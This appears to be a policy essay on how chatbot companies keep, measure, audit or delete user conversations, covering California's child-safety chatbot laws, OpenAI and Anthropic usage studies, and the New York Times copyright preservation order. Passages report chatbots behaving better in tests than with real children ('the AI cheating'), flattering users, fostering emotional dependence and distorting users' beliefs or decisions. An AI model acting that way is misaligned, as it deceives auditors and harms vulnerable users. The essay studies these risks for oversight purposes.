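Operators with less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous year must preserve conversations from July 2027 but are exempt from audits until 2032. A small companion app could preserve a conversation in 2027 and lawfully delete it in 2030 without an auditor ever checking whether the app had preserved the right conversations. Companies that make specialist companion apps tend to be much smaller than those that make general assistants, so the exemption may well cover many of the products that children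 use for companionship.

#### Which version of the section applies

The Legislature wrote two versions of section 21814 because it did not know whether AB 1405, a separate bill on auditors, would become law. One version was to apply if AB 1405 failed, and the other applies if it takes effect by January 1, 2027. AB 1405 became law on September 9, 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). California statutes normally take effect on the following January 1, so the second version should apply.

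Both versions set the same schedule and give the auditor the same access to documents. But the dropped version would have required auditors to certify their results under penalty of perjury and to describe their methods and "the nature of the information reviewed," so a reader of the report could have seen whether the auditor had looked at any conversations. It also contained detailed rules on the auditor's independence. The remaining version leaves such matters to AB 1405.

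AB 1405 requires a state agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may conduct covered audits. They may not have financial interests that would impair their independence, or negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. The first child safety audits are due the same day, so unless the registry opens early, auditors will do much of the first round before they can register and become subject to AB 1405's independence rules. For that round, the main safeguard in Adam's Law itself would be its definition of an audit as the work of an "independent third-party auditor."

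Newsom signed a third bill on the same day as AB 1405, according to CIO Dive. That bill, SB 813, concerns how outside organisations assess AI systems. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the June draft, under which a new commission would write minimum standards for checking compliance with state law and advanced standards for systems that go well beyond it. The advanced standards would cover "demonstrable outcomes" as well as safeguards. If the standards do cover outcomes in practice, the commission could ask auditors to sample real conversations, which Adam's Law does not do.

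#### What the auditor may see

The operator must give the auditor "all documentation reasonably necessary" for the audit, and must keep it while the chatbot is deployed and for five years afterward. For a chatbot launched in 2027 and withdrawn in 2033, that means until 2038. This provision, one of the law's strongest, should cover policies, test results and configuration records, which reveal little about anyone.

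It is unclear whether transcripts count as documentation. An auditor has to report whether the operator "adhered to" its policies, and it is hard to see how anyone could check compliance with a crisis protocol without reading some of the chatbot's replies to children in crisis. But if transcripts are documentation, the operator must keep the ones the auditor needs for the life of the product plus five years. Lawmakers set a separate three-year minimum for preserved conversations, which suggests that they did not consider those conversations documentation. An operator would therefore have a reasonable argument for refusing auditors access to transcripts.

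To protect trade secrets, security or privacy, operators may also require the auditor to read documents on the operator's premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits are reasonable for children's conversations about suicide but harder to justify for a log of safety thresholds, which an auditor may need to analyse for weeks with software the operator does not own.

Few people will read the full audit report. The operator sends a summary to the state's Attorney General within 30 business days and posts a high-level summary on its website within 90 days. The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause," with reasonable redactions, and must keep it confidential. The full report must include evidence of the tests behind the operator's safeguards, but an outside researcher would see only the web summary.

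### How the bill became narrower

Earlier drafts would have given outsiders more information. The June version would have required annual audits and sent the full reports to the Attorney General, who could have shared them with researchers under confidentiality agreements (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119 (Padilla)*, 2026). Researchers could also have applied for anonymized, aggregated audit data. However, the draft would have made operators delete children's chats within 48 hours by default, so the reports would have covered fewer surviving conversations. The signed law has no 48-hour rule and gives researchers no access. It also omits the Attorney General's planned yearly public report, as the successive summaries collected by CalMatters (2026) show.

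Business groups had asked for some of these changes. The California Chamber of Commerce (2026), writing in April for itself and four other associations, argued that outside audits "generally do not advance safety objectives." It complained that companies under the EU's Digital Services Act had spent millions on a small pool of qualified auditors and began the next audit as soon as one ended. It also argued that auditors need clear standards, and that even academics who have spent their careers studying technology's effects have not reached firm conclusions.

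The last point is a good reason not to ask an auditing firm whether a chatbot made a child lonely, but it doesn't justify keeping the evidence from the academics. The Chamber also opposed sharing audit reports with researchers and advocacy groups, because it thought this would expose sensitive business information and invite conflicts of interest. TechNet, another trade association, told the Assembly committee that lawmakers had already removed an audit requirement from SB 243 the year before. The American Innovators Network, which represents startups, objected to the cost. The industry failed to prevent an audit requirement, but it got most of what it wanted on who could read the audits.

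Pressure for fewer audits came both from companies and from Oakland Privacy, which wanted the bill to protect adults as well and recommended auditing every two years.

OpenAI supported the final bill. In an August 28 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2026) listed independent audits among the provisions it favored, but not the duty to preserve conversations. It defended memory as a safety feature that lets ChatGPT "recognize concerning patterns." This is close to the argument for linked histories, except that the company itself would look for the patterns.

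The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, also tried to speak to Newsom in the week before the bill passed, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Tried to Lobby Gavin Newsom*, which relied on Politico's reporting. Late amendments that week narrowed the situations in which families could sue. Gizmodo could not establish whether Altman had any part in them, and a person familiar with the matter denied that the two had spoken directly.

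Some children's advocates thought the bill too weak. The Children's Advocacy Institute (2026), part of the University of San Diego's law school, opposed the version introduced in the spring unless lawmakers amended it to bar companies from emotionally manipulating children and to cover less severe harms. The California Legislature's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* quotes the institute's warning that the greatest threat to risk assessment is "the AI cheating." By July the institute supported the bill on the condition that lawmakers borrow from a stricter New York bill.

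The signed law meets some of these demands by requiring operators to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child, flattering children excessively or encouraging them to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. It does not address the warning about cheating. If a chatbot behaves better in tests than with real children, an auditor who reads only the test results will approve it. The obvious check is to compare those results with real conversations.

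A clear weakness of the narrow approach is that the law forbids encouraging reliance but requires companies to preserve only conversations about self-harm. If a chatbot told a lonely 14-year-old every night that it understood her better than her friends did, section 21812.5 would not require the company to keep those conversations.

### Who is left out

The preservation duty protects only people under 18. The Assembly committee's list of deaths in support of the bill includes that of a 23-year-old Texan who had messaged ChatGPT for four hours beforehand, but the duty would not have covered his conversations. SB 243 can still help adults in crisis because it requires a protocol for referring users to crisis services, but that requirement does not oblige companies to keep a record of the response.

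Operators must also choose between determining each user's age and applying some of the children's protections to everyone. Those protections are the crisis protocol, the other safeguards in that part of the law and the limits on using data, but not the preservation section. According to Eichen and Leong, an operator that keeps minors off its service only has to check ages and publish a description of how it does so. If a 15-year-old got past the check, the operator might have no duty under this law to preserve her conversations.

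Researchers who study children face another obstacle. Section 21813 allows an operator to use or share a child's personal information from the chatbot only to provide the service, to protect safety and security, or to comply with the law and defend legal claims. It does not list research as a permitted purpose. A company that wanted to help could argue that a study of suicide referrals protects user safety, but a cautious one would refuse and could cite the law as its reason. Properly anonymized data would fall outside the restriction, since California's privacy law does not treat it as personal information. But months of one teenager's conversations, full of friends' names and family quarrels, are very hard to anonymize.

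Lawmakers could fix these gaps by requiring companies to preserve a conversation whenever they find imminent danger, however they respond to it, by extending that duty to adults, and by adding approved research to the permitted purposes. The harder problem is that a company would still keep only the conversations in which it noticed the danger.

### Preservation and audit rules elsewhere

Other governments have mostly chosen different approaches. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Congress in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors. An effective ban would leave few children's conversations to preserve, but it would provide no evidence about the adults who continued to use the companions.

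China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. They would require a security assessment when a service reached a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, regardless of its revenue. A company with many users and little income would therefore come under review in China years before it did in California. The draft would also let users delete their chat histories, which protects their privacy but means that an assessor could confirm the safeguards were in place and still be unable to read the deleted conversations.

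## The case for keeping measurements instead of conversations

An auditor loses less when a company deletes a conversation if the company measured it first. The company can run automatic checks on every conversation, add up the results, and then delete the text on whatever schedule users prefer. The auditor never sees what anyone wrote, but can find out how many users mentioned suicide last month, how often the chatbot referred them to help, and whether either number has changed since the spring.

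A classifier, usually a language model with written instructions in recent studies, labels each conversation using a fixed set of questions. The company stores the labels and totals them by week, age bracket and model version. Suppose that 41,300 users aged 13 to 17 opened an app in one week and 212 of them triggered the label for suicidal thoughts. The company would keep those two numbers. If two of the 212 lived in Wyoming, the company would leave that entry blank in a breakdown by state, because a classmate might guess who they were. It would also have to leave at least one other state blank so that nobody could find Wyoming's number by subtracting the other states from the total.

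These weekly totals could cover people whom California's preservation duty leaves out, including adults and teenagers who grow dependent without mentioning self-harm. A thief who stole them would learn almost nothing about any individual. But they would be of little use to a family. If they had been the only surviving records, Adam Raine's parents could have learned how many teenagers ChatGPT flagged in April 2025, but not what it had told their son.

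### What OpenAI has measured

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and MIT, tested the idea on more than 3 million real conversations. They ran about 36 million automatic classifications, and no person read the conversations. The paper also summarizes the 28-day trial by Fang and colleagues.

"Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT" describes 25 classifiers. Five check a whole conversation for broad signs of problems such as loneliness or dependence on the chatbot. The other 20 look for narrower signs, such as the chatbot calling the user "honey" or "sweetie," and run only if a related broad classifier has flagged the conversation. This saves a lot of computing, because most conversations contain little emotion.

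The researchers studied people who used Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to ChatGPT aloud. Each day they added the 1,000 heaviest users to a group they were tracking, and they compared this group with randomly chosen voice users. Their closest analysis covered about 6,000 heavy users who spoke mostly English. Most of these users almost never triggered most of the labels, but the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few did so in more than half of their conversations.

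Phang and colleagues also linked the labels to internal user codes, so they could see how each person changed over three months. Among heavy users with at least 14 days of use, most stayed level or showed fewer emotional signs, while a small group showed more. This is good evidence that an auditor could look for growing dependence in linked labels without keeping the text. But the researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or something in the users' lives caused the increases. A three-month record of someone's loneliness scores is also still sensitive, even without their messages.

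Outsiders can check part of this work because the researchers published the classifiers' instructions, which anyone can run on other conversations. In a survey the researchers also ran, among about 400 respondents who spoke mostly English, those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the broad labels more often, which suggests that the labels detect something real. But the researchers tested each classifier on only a small set of OpenAI's own examples, and outsiders can't rerun the classifiers on the 3 million conversations.

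Even the unit of counting affects the reported rate. Phang and colleagues reported the share of conversations that triggered a label, while Fang and colleagues, analysing the same trial, reported the share of messages. One "sweetie" in a two-hour chat would flag the whole conversation under the first method, but only one message among hundreds under the second.

The researchers kept no text for the study, but OpenAI presumably kept its own copies of the conversations under its usual rules. So the researchers showed that a company can measure conversations without anyone reading them, but they didn't show what an auditor would lose if the company deleted the originals.

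#### The October 2025 figures

The best-known figures of this kind are in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users fall into more than one group, so the shares can't be added together. The Australian Psychological Society calculated that, with 800 million weekly users, the first two shares equal 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

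A weekly share does not measure how long each user's trouble lasts. If the same people showed heightened attachment every week, 0.15% of regular users would be affected over a year. They would be a small group with a lasting problem, which is what dependence looks like. If different people showed it each week, the yearly share would be 52 times as large, about 7.8%, and each of them would have had one bad week. OpenAI could tell these cases apart by linking each user's labels across weeks, as Phang and colleagues did.

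OpenAI also estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model had reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its standards, by 65% in conversations about suicide and self-harm and by about 80% in those about emotional reliance. It did not give the starting rates, so an auditor can't tell from these figures whether a 65% reduction took failures from 10% of replies to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. The company did publish scores from its internal tests, but it chose hard cases for them and warned that their error rates don't represent ordinary use.

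More than 170 clinicians helped with this work, and psychiatrists and psychologists among them reviewed over 1,800 replies. They agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable. Their reviews are useful evidence about the replies, but they do not test the weekly shares. The public has to trust OpenAI's classifiers for those, and the announcement does not include the classifiers' instructions or error rates.

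OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially and that later figures might not be comparable. Deleting the text makes this problem worse, because a company with a better classifier can't apply it to last year's conversations. The company could avoid a sudden break in the figures by running the old and new classifiers side by side for a few weeks before retiring the old one, so that an auditor could see how much of any change came from the new classifier.

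### Finding patterns nobody has defined

Counting works only for harms that somebody has already defined, which was one of the Center for Humane Technology's reasons for wanting transcripts. Anthropic has built a tool that partly meets this objection. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system in which AI assistants analyse conversations and report general patterns. Willison (2024), in a blog post also called *Clio*, explains that Claude summarizes the conversations and groups similar ones, with the aim of filtering out private details before people see the groups. The system also applies a minimum group size, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*

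Clio has found mistakes that a fixed set of labels would miss. According to *What LLM Users Want*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it revealed groups of conversations that Anthropic's safety classifier had wrongly flagged or failed to flag. An audit of distress handling could use such groups to look for people the classifier missed.

The minimum group size protects privacy but makes rare harms harder to find. Some users in the study of delusional spirals pasted ritual messages into new chats. If only a dozen people did this and the minimum were 50, they would never appear as a separate group, though someone reading a few complete histories might still notice the pattern.

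#### Anthropic's study of disempowerment

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Clio to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 12 to 19, 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgments or take over their personal decisions. An earlier Anthropic study, by McCain and colleagues, looked at companionship.

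A small model first discarded conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of risk. It also rated the user's vulnerability, emotional attachment to the chatbot and dependence on it, and then described the behavior it had found. The system grouped these descriptions and produced summaries with illustrative quotes that were not users' exact words.

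The model rated 0.076% of the conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and about one in 300 as showing severe vulnerability. In conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 8% had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds of harm, compared with less than 1% in software development. The summaries are more revealing than the rates. One group of users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, and appeared to send them with few changes. Another called the chatbot "Master" or "owner" and asked its permission for basic decisions, a pattern few auditors would have thought to write a label for in advance.

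For privacy reasons, the researchers could look at only one conversation at a time. A user counted as severely dependent if she wrote, for example, that she couldn't get through the day without the chatbot, but she would not count if she came back every night and never mentioned it. Anthropic's method therefore protects users' privacy better than OpenAI's linked labels did, but it is worse at detecting gradual dependence.

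Sharma and colleagues published their rating instructions, so outsiders can read and reuse them. But outsiders have to trust the company for the choice of conversations and the ratings themselves. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. On a four-level scale, that counts a "severe" conversation rated "moderate" as close enough, and the headline figures are about severe conversations. The first model also discarded about a tenth of the conversations that should have gone on to the second stage.

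To make such a comparison, people have to read some conversations. A company that deleted nearly everything would still need a small set of real chats, kept with users' permission, to check whether its labels were right. It would have to refresh the set as users and models changed.

The study also shows that a company can easily measure the wrong thing. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm. If a company recorded only user satisfaction, these conversations would look like some of its best.

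Changes over time are hard to interpret too. In a separate set of conversations that users had given feedback on, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise was clearest after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released new models. But the kind of people who gave feedback may also have changed, and Sharma and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

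### The counts that states require

American states have begun to require companies to publish numbers, but far fewer than OpenAI and Anthropic have published voluntarily. Under SB 243, which California signed into law in October 2025, operators of companion chatbots must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention, beginning July 1, 2027. The text of the law, in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), lists three items:

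- the number of times the operator showed users a notice referring them to crisis services in the previous calendar year
- its protocols for detecting, removing and responding to users' suicidal thoughts
- its protocols for prohibiting chatbot responses about suicidal thoughts or actions.

The office must post data from the reports on its website. The first ones should cover 2026.

The report must contain "only the information listed" and no identifiers or personal information about users. The ban on identifiers is sensible, since a count doesn't need anyone's name, but the word "only" also excludes figures needed to interpret the count. An operator could perhaps describe its risk threshold as part of its detection protocol, but it could not include the number of users, the number of conversations or the number of different people referred. On referral counts alone, a company with 5,000 referrals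 among 10 million users would look worse than one with 4,000 among 100,000. The law requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation," but it does not require operators to report what they measure. It also does not specify whether the count covers only Californians.

Oregon and Washington passed their own laws in March 2026, and both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Oregon's operators must post the number of referrals and details of their protocols on public websites by December 31 each year, according to the Oregon Legislature's *SB 1546 B Staff Measure Summary*. An earlier version of the bill would have had them send the report to the state health authority instead. They must also explain how clinical best practices guide the chatbot when a user continues to express suicidal thoughts after a referral, according to the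 law firm Miller Nash. This is the only item in the three states' reports that specifically concerns what happens after a referral, although it requires operators to describe a policy, not report results.

Washington requires chatbot operators to publish their protocols and the number of referral notices they issued the previous year on their websites and apps, according to the law firm Hunton. Washington counts eating disorders as self-harm, so a company's number there may include conversations it would leave out elsewhere. It is unclear whether the first count should include referrals from before the law took effect, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq.

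Other states focus on safeguards. Orrick reports that since November 2025 New York has required operators of AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services, and that new laws in Nebraska and Idaho take effect in July 2027. Orrick's summary mentions annual filings only for Oregon, but it leaves out California's, so other states may also require them. By June 2026, more than 35 states had introduced or enacted restrictions on companion chatbots, according to MLex.

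*Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (Gluck, 2026) describes the Oregon and Washington laws as a new generation that also covers how companies design chatbots to keep people engaged. But the number these states require is still a count of crisis referrals, which can't show whether anyone is becoming dependent.

#### Why a count of referrals is ambiguous

Suppose a company reports 6,000 referrals one year and 9,000 the next. The invented figures below show three ways this could happen.

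| | Conversations showing suicidal thoughts | Correctly referred | Referred by mistake | Total referrals | Missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First year | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Second year, more distress | 16,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Second year, better detection | 10,000 | 8,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 2,000 |
| Second year, lower threshold | 10,000 | 5,500 | 3,500 | 9,000 | 4,500 |

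The public would see only the totals. If more users had been in distress, the company would have missed 8,000 conversations in the second year, but if its classifier had improved, it would have missed 2,000. If the company had lowered its threshold, most of the extra referrals would have gone to people who didn't need them.

The number could also rise because the app had more users, or because the company began showing the crisis line after every worrying message instead of once per conversation. A fall is just as ambiguous, because a company could lower the number by raising its threshold for showing the crisis line. Its report would then look better even though its users were worse off.

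Configuration records and a count of the people referred would help an auditor rule out some of these explanations. Somebody would still have to check a sample of the conversations that the classifier did not flag to estimate how many it missed.

### What the Federal Trade Commission asked for

The most thorough official request for measurements came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2025). In September 2025 it voted 3 to 0 to send orders about chatbots to seven companies, including X.AI, using its power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose.

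The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* gave each company 45 days to answer questions that mostly went back to January 2022. The agency wanted monthly figures for each age group, including the median, 75th and 95th percentiles of users' daily minutes with the chatbot. These would show more about heavy use than an average. But Phang and colleagues selected users who were among the 1,000 heaviest on a particular day, and even the 95th percentile might show little about such people.

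The companies also had to describe how they looked for negative effects after releasing a product, for example with classifiers, human reviewers or complaints. The FTC defined negative effects to include those of "extended or excessive use." For each chatbot output that a company had linked to such an effect, it had to report the date, the user's age group where applicable, the kind of harm and what the company did about it. It also had to provide monthly counts of complaints and any internal figures on minors' use, such as the time of day and the signals that triggered a review.

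Other questions required the companies to list the summaries and inferences they generated from users' conversations, and to explain how long they stored each kind of data and how long they kept it after a user asked them to delete it. An auditor could use the answers to work out which measurements the companies would still have after deleting the conversations.

But the agency could obtain only what the companies already had. If a company had never tried to measure dependence, it could truthfully answer that it had no figures. The log of harmful outputs had the same weakness, because it covered only those the company had identified. State lawmakers could avoid part of this problem by specifying in advance what companies must measure.

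The public has learned little from the orders so far. The agency had yet to publish its report in June 2026, according to *US FTC's study on chatbot industry could shape future legislation, Ferguson says* (Miller and Swift, 2026). The agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told Miller and Swift that the report could give lawmakers the empirical evidence they need in a debate that has relied on anecdotes and prominent incidents. But under its order, the FTC will publish confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form, so readers may not be able to compare companies. In September 2026, CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reported on a separate investigation that includes Anthropic, which was not among the original seven companies.

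## The case for deleting conversations quickly

A company can count conversations and still keep the text for years, so measurement alone does not protect privacy. People who favor quick deletion want the text gone within weeks, or even hours. They argue that deletion is the only protection that does not depend on how somebody behaves later, because nobody can steal, sell or subpoena a conversation that no longer exists. If the text is kept, a company that promised never to sell it may go bankrupt, change owners or lose a lawsuit, and employees may read chats they have no reason to read.

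Users tell chatbots about illnesses, abuse and suicidal thoughts, sometimes before they tell any person. These conversations need the most protection, but they are often the ones an auditor most wants to read. Storing conversations puts everyone who confides in a chatbot at risk, including the great majority whom it never harms. If a company keeps conversations for three years instead of 30 days, a thief who breaks in could get about 36 times as many conversations.

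Quick deletion may also help people speak freely. Someone who thinks an employer could one day read about her panic attacks may leave them out, or may not ask for help at all.

### What users do when they expect storage

In August and September 2024, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues interviewed 21 American adults who used chatbots such as ChatGPT for mental health support at least once a month (*Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, 2025). They left the word "privacy" out of their recruitment materials to avoid attracting people who already worried about it.

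Thirteen participants worried that employers, insurers or other outsiders would see their chats, and five worried about hackers. Seven wrongly believed that HIPAA, the American health privacy law, protected what they typed. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how companies stored or used their data.

Ten participants withheld details, disguised them or took technical precautions. One asked the chatbot to treat her troubles as those of a 65-year-old woman in a book. This is a problem for auditors too, because a classifier or a person reading the transcript could easily mistake her conversation for fiction. Users who know that a company keeps everything may be less truthful with its chatbot.

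There is less evidence that storage drives people away. None of the 21 participants wanted to stop using their chatbot. One woman felt less safe the more deeply she went into her feelings, but thought that "the benefits outweigh the risks." Five participants hoped their data would help improve AI or help other people. But the study included only people who already used a chatbot for support, which left out anyone whom privacy worries had kept away.

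Kwesi and colleagues recommend that "ephemeral or short-term storage of chat logs should be the default," with longer storage for users who choose it. Their reason is that most participants never changed their privacy settings, even when doing so might have eased their worries. This is a good argument for a protective default, but the interviews don't show how short the storage period should be. They also wrongly treat 30 days as ChatGPT's default limit for all chats.

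### Leaks that deletion cannot stop

Chatbot websites, like other commercial sites, often load code from outside companies that measure traffic or target advertising. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots and recorded what the websites sent out. Seventeen sent information to at least one outside company. Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn sent the readable text of the prompt and parts of the reply to Microsoft Clarity, which lets website owners replay a visitor's session.

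*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2027) reports a larger test, run in May 2026, of 42 chatbots, 17 of which specialize in health, law or education. The researchers held more than one conversation on each, which mattered because many chatbots summarize the first prompt in a title, and outside trackers may pick up that title as an ordinary page heading. Half of the 42 sent conversation titles to trackers, and nine sent prompts word for word. In 15 cases, the same outside company received the conversation's title or text and the user's email address, sometimes scrambled. One leaked health prompt, written by the researchers for the test, was about anxiety and trouble sleeping.

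These findings are a good reason to distrust companies with intimate text, but they do little to support short retention. The leaks happen while the person is using the chatbot, so deleting the conversation even an hour later would not prevent them. An advertising company could even keep a conversation's title after the conversation itself had been deleted and auditors could no longer read it. Removing trackers from chat pages would help more. Private modes might too, since Jazlan and colleagues found that none of the seven chatbots with such a mode exposed the conversation or the user's identity to outside companies when it was on.

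### Laws that limit storage

California's consumer privacy law lets people ask companies above a certain size to delete personal information the companies have collected from them. Companies can refuse in some cases, such as when another law requires them to keep it. They also must not keep personal information longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed. Kwesi and colleagues criticize the law for relying on people to protect themselves. One of their participants made a similar point about technical precautions: "someone in crisis isn't going to stop and think to enable a VPN."

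California lawmakers considered requiring children's chatbot conversations to be deleted by default. The April 2026 draft of AB 2023, a companion chatbot bill parallel to SB 1119, would have put children's accounts in "ephemeral mode" unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember earlier conversations. In this mode, any conversation history, interaction log or personal input would have been permanently deleted within 48 hours (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 2023*, 2026). The enacted version of SB 1119 does not include this mode.

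The draft's ephemeral mode would have stopped a chatbot from drawing on past conversations and also deleted the records. A company can do the first without the second, so lawmakers could have kept them separate. Deletion would have made other parts of the bill harder to carry out. Operators would have had up to 24 hours to tell a parent that a child was at substantial risk, so a parent who heard at the deadline might have had only a day to ask for the conversation before it was deleted. Operators would also have had to assess risks using data from actual use and undergo yearly audits, but few children's conversations more than two days old would have been available.

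Even privacy groups don't always ask for quick deletion. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) sets out in full a model bill that the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) wrote with two other advocacy groups, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. Under the bill, companies could keep chat logs for up to ten years, or longer if another law required it.

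The bill protects users mainly by limiting what companies can do with the logs. Companies could not sell the logs or use them to target advertising. They could train models on adults' conversations only with consent, and could not train on minors' conversations at all. Users could download any of their logs that the company still had, and could sue for at least $5,000 per breach of the bill's privacy rules.

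The bill would require government bodies to get a wiretap warrant to obtain chat logs. This would protect users from casual police searches, but it could keep a consumer protection agency from reading transcripts, because American wiretap warrants are mostly used in criminal investigations. A state that adopted the bill and wanted regulators to audit harm would probably need an exception.

### The court order that stopped OpenAI from deleting chats

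A copyright case provides the best evidence of what happens when a chatbot company is forced to keep conversations. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI systems, and other news publishers later joined. The publishers also alleged that people used ChatGPT to read their articles without paying, and they wanted chat logs as evidence.

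In January 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge handling the evidence, refused to make OpenAI keep everything, but she asked why the company couldn't separate or anonymize the chats that users had asked it to delete. The publishers tried again in May, and she ordered OpenAI to preserve and set aside all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

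According to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (Lightcap, 2025), the order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most business use of OpenAI's API. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, whose text OpenAI never stores. Companion apps built on OpenAI's models were also covered unless the app company had such an agreement. People on the covered ChatGPT plans, including teenagers with free accounts, could no longer have their chats permanently deleted.

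#### What each side argued

In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation et al.*, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, the publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall would be more likely to delete their chats, so the surviving chats would understate the problem. They also alleged that OpenAI had been deleting a significant portion of its consumer logs since the lawsuit began.

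The next day, OpenAI asked Wang to reconsider in a letter saying the order forced it to disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people (OpenAI, 2025). After she declined, it objected to the district judge in June. OpenAI (2025) argued that the tens of billions of chats it kept even without the order were more than enough for a representative sample, and that the publishers had no evidence of users deleting chats to hide what they had done. It said the publishers had implicitly conceded that at least 99.994% of the logs they wanted kept were irrelevant to their claims. It also said full compliance would take months of engineering work and break its promises to users.

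The publishers' argument about deleted chats is stronger for an audit of harm than it was for copyright, because people in crisis have more reason to delete what they wrote. Even a large sample of the conversations that remain could make users look less troubled than they are.

Wang asked for a way to test whether the chats marked for deletion differed from the rest. OpenAI proposed one, and she told the parties to pursue it. A harm audit could use a similar test. In the weeks between a user's request and permanent deletion, the company could run the same classifiers on deleted and surviving chats and keep only the share of each group that was flagged. The auditor would learn how much deletion distorts the records, and the company would not have to keep chats that users wanted deleted.

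#### How the duty ended

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, under the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). The company still had to keep the data it had already preserved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of website domains, most of them news sites, wherever the users were.

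Lightcap wrote that OpenAI would store the remaining chats, which dated from April to September 2025, and that only a small legal and security team could open them. The April chats were presumably still awaiting permanent deletion when the order arrived.

#### The 20 million conversations

The publishers obtained far more from the chats that OpenAI had kept in the ordinary course of business. They first demanded 1.4 billion conversations, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. In November 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million, with names and other private details removed or masked. OpenAI had offered to search for the conversations that involved the publishers and hand over only those, but Wang rejected that offer, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

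District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, he accepted that users had "sincere" privacy interests but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the court's confidentiality order protected those interests well enough. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped phone calls. Stein replied that ChatGPT's users, unlike the people on those calls, had "voluntarily submitted their communications" to the company.

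In a December filing, OpenAI (2025) also opposed an order to give the same 20 million logs to the plaintiffs in a related class action. In March 2026, Wang ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

The most persuasive example for defenders of quick deletion is a legal dispute about newspaper articles in which people's conversations became evidence, although almost none of those people were involved in the dispute. If companies kept an archive for safety audits, anyone who could show a court that it was relevant to their case could make similar demands. Removing names would not fully protect the people whose conversations were in the archive.

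Damage to users' trust is harder to detect. OpenAI warned that the order would cause it, but the company's services have since grown from hundreds of millions of users to more than a billion a week. People may still have become more guarded in what they typed, as half of those in the interview study were, and growth figures don't measure that.

### What deletion takes from injured users

In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*). OpenAI called the allegations false and accused the publishers of trying to invade people's privacy. Whoever is right, a company that faces lawsuits has its own reasons to favor deletion, since deleting a chat can protect the company from embarrassment as well as the user.

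Families have more to lose than newspapers do. If Adam Raine's account had been in ephemeral mode, his parents would have found at most the last two days of his conversations. They might never have learned that he had confided in a chatbot. OpenAI would have lost evidence too, since its defense also relies on the chats. Scheduled deletion removes a conversation a set time after it takes place, but a family usually learns that it needs the record only after something terrible has happened.

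EPIC's bill would give users the right to download their own logs, which would help some of those who are injured. But the right covers only logs the company still has, and it does not extend to the parents of a user who has died.

This objection is strong against automatic deletion after 48 hours, which destroys the record before most people could know they need it. It is weaker when an adult has asked for the deletion. She may regret the request later, but it was her conversation, and the chance that somebody will one day want to read it is not a good enough reason to override her choice.

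### Whether Europe could require records for audits

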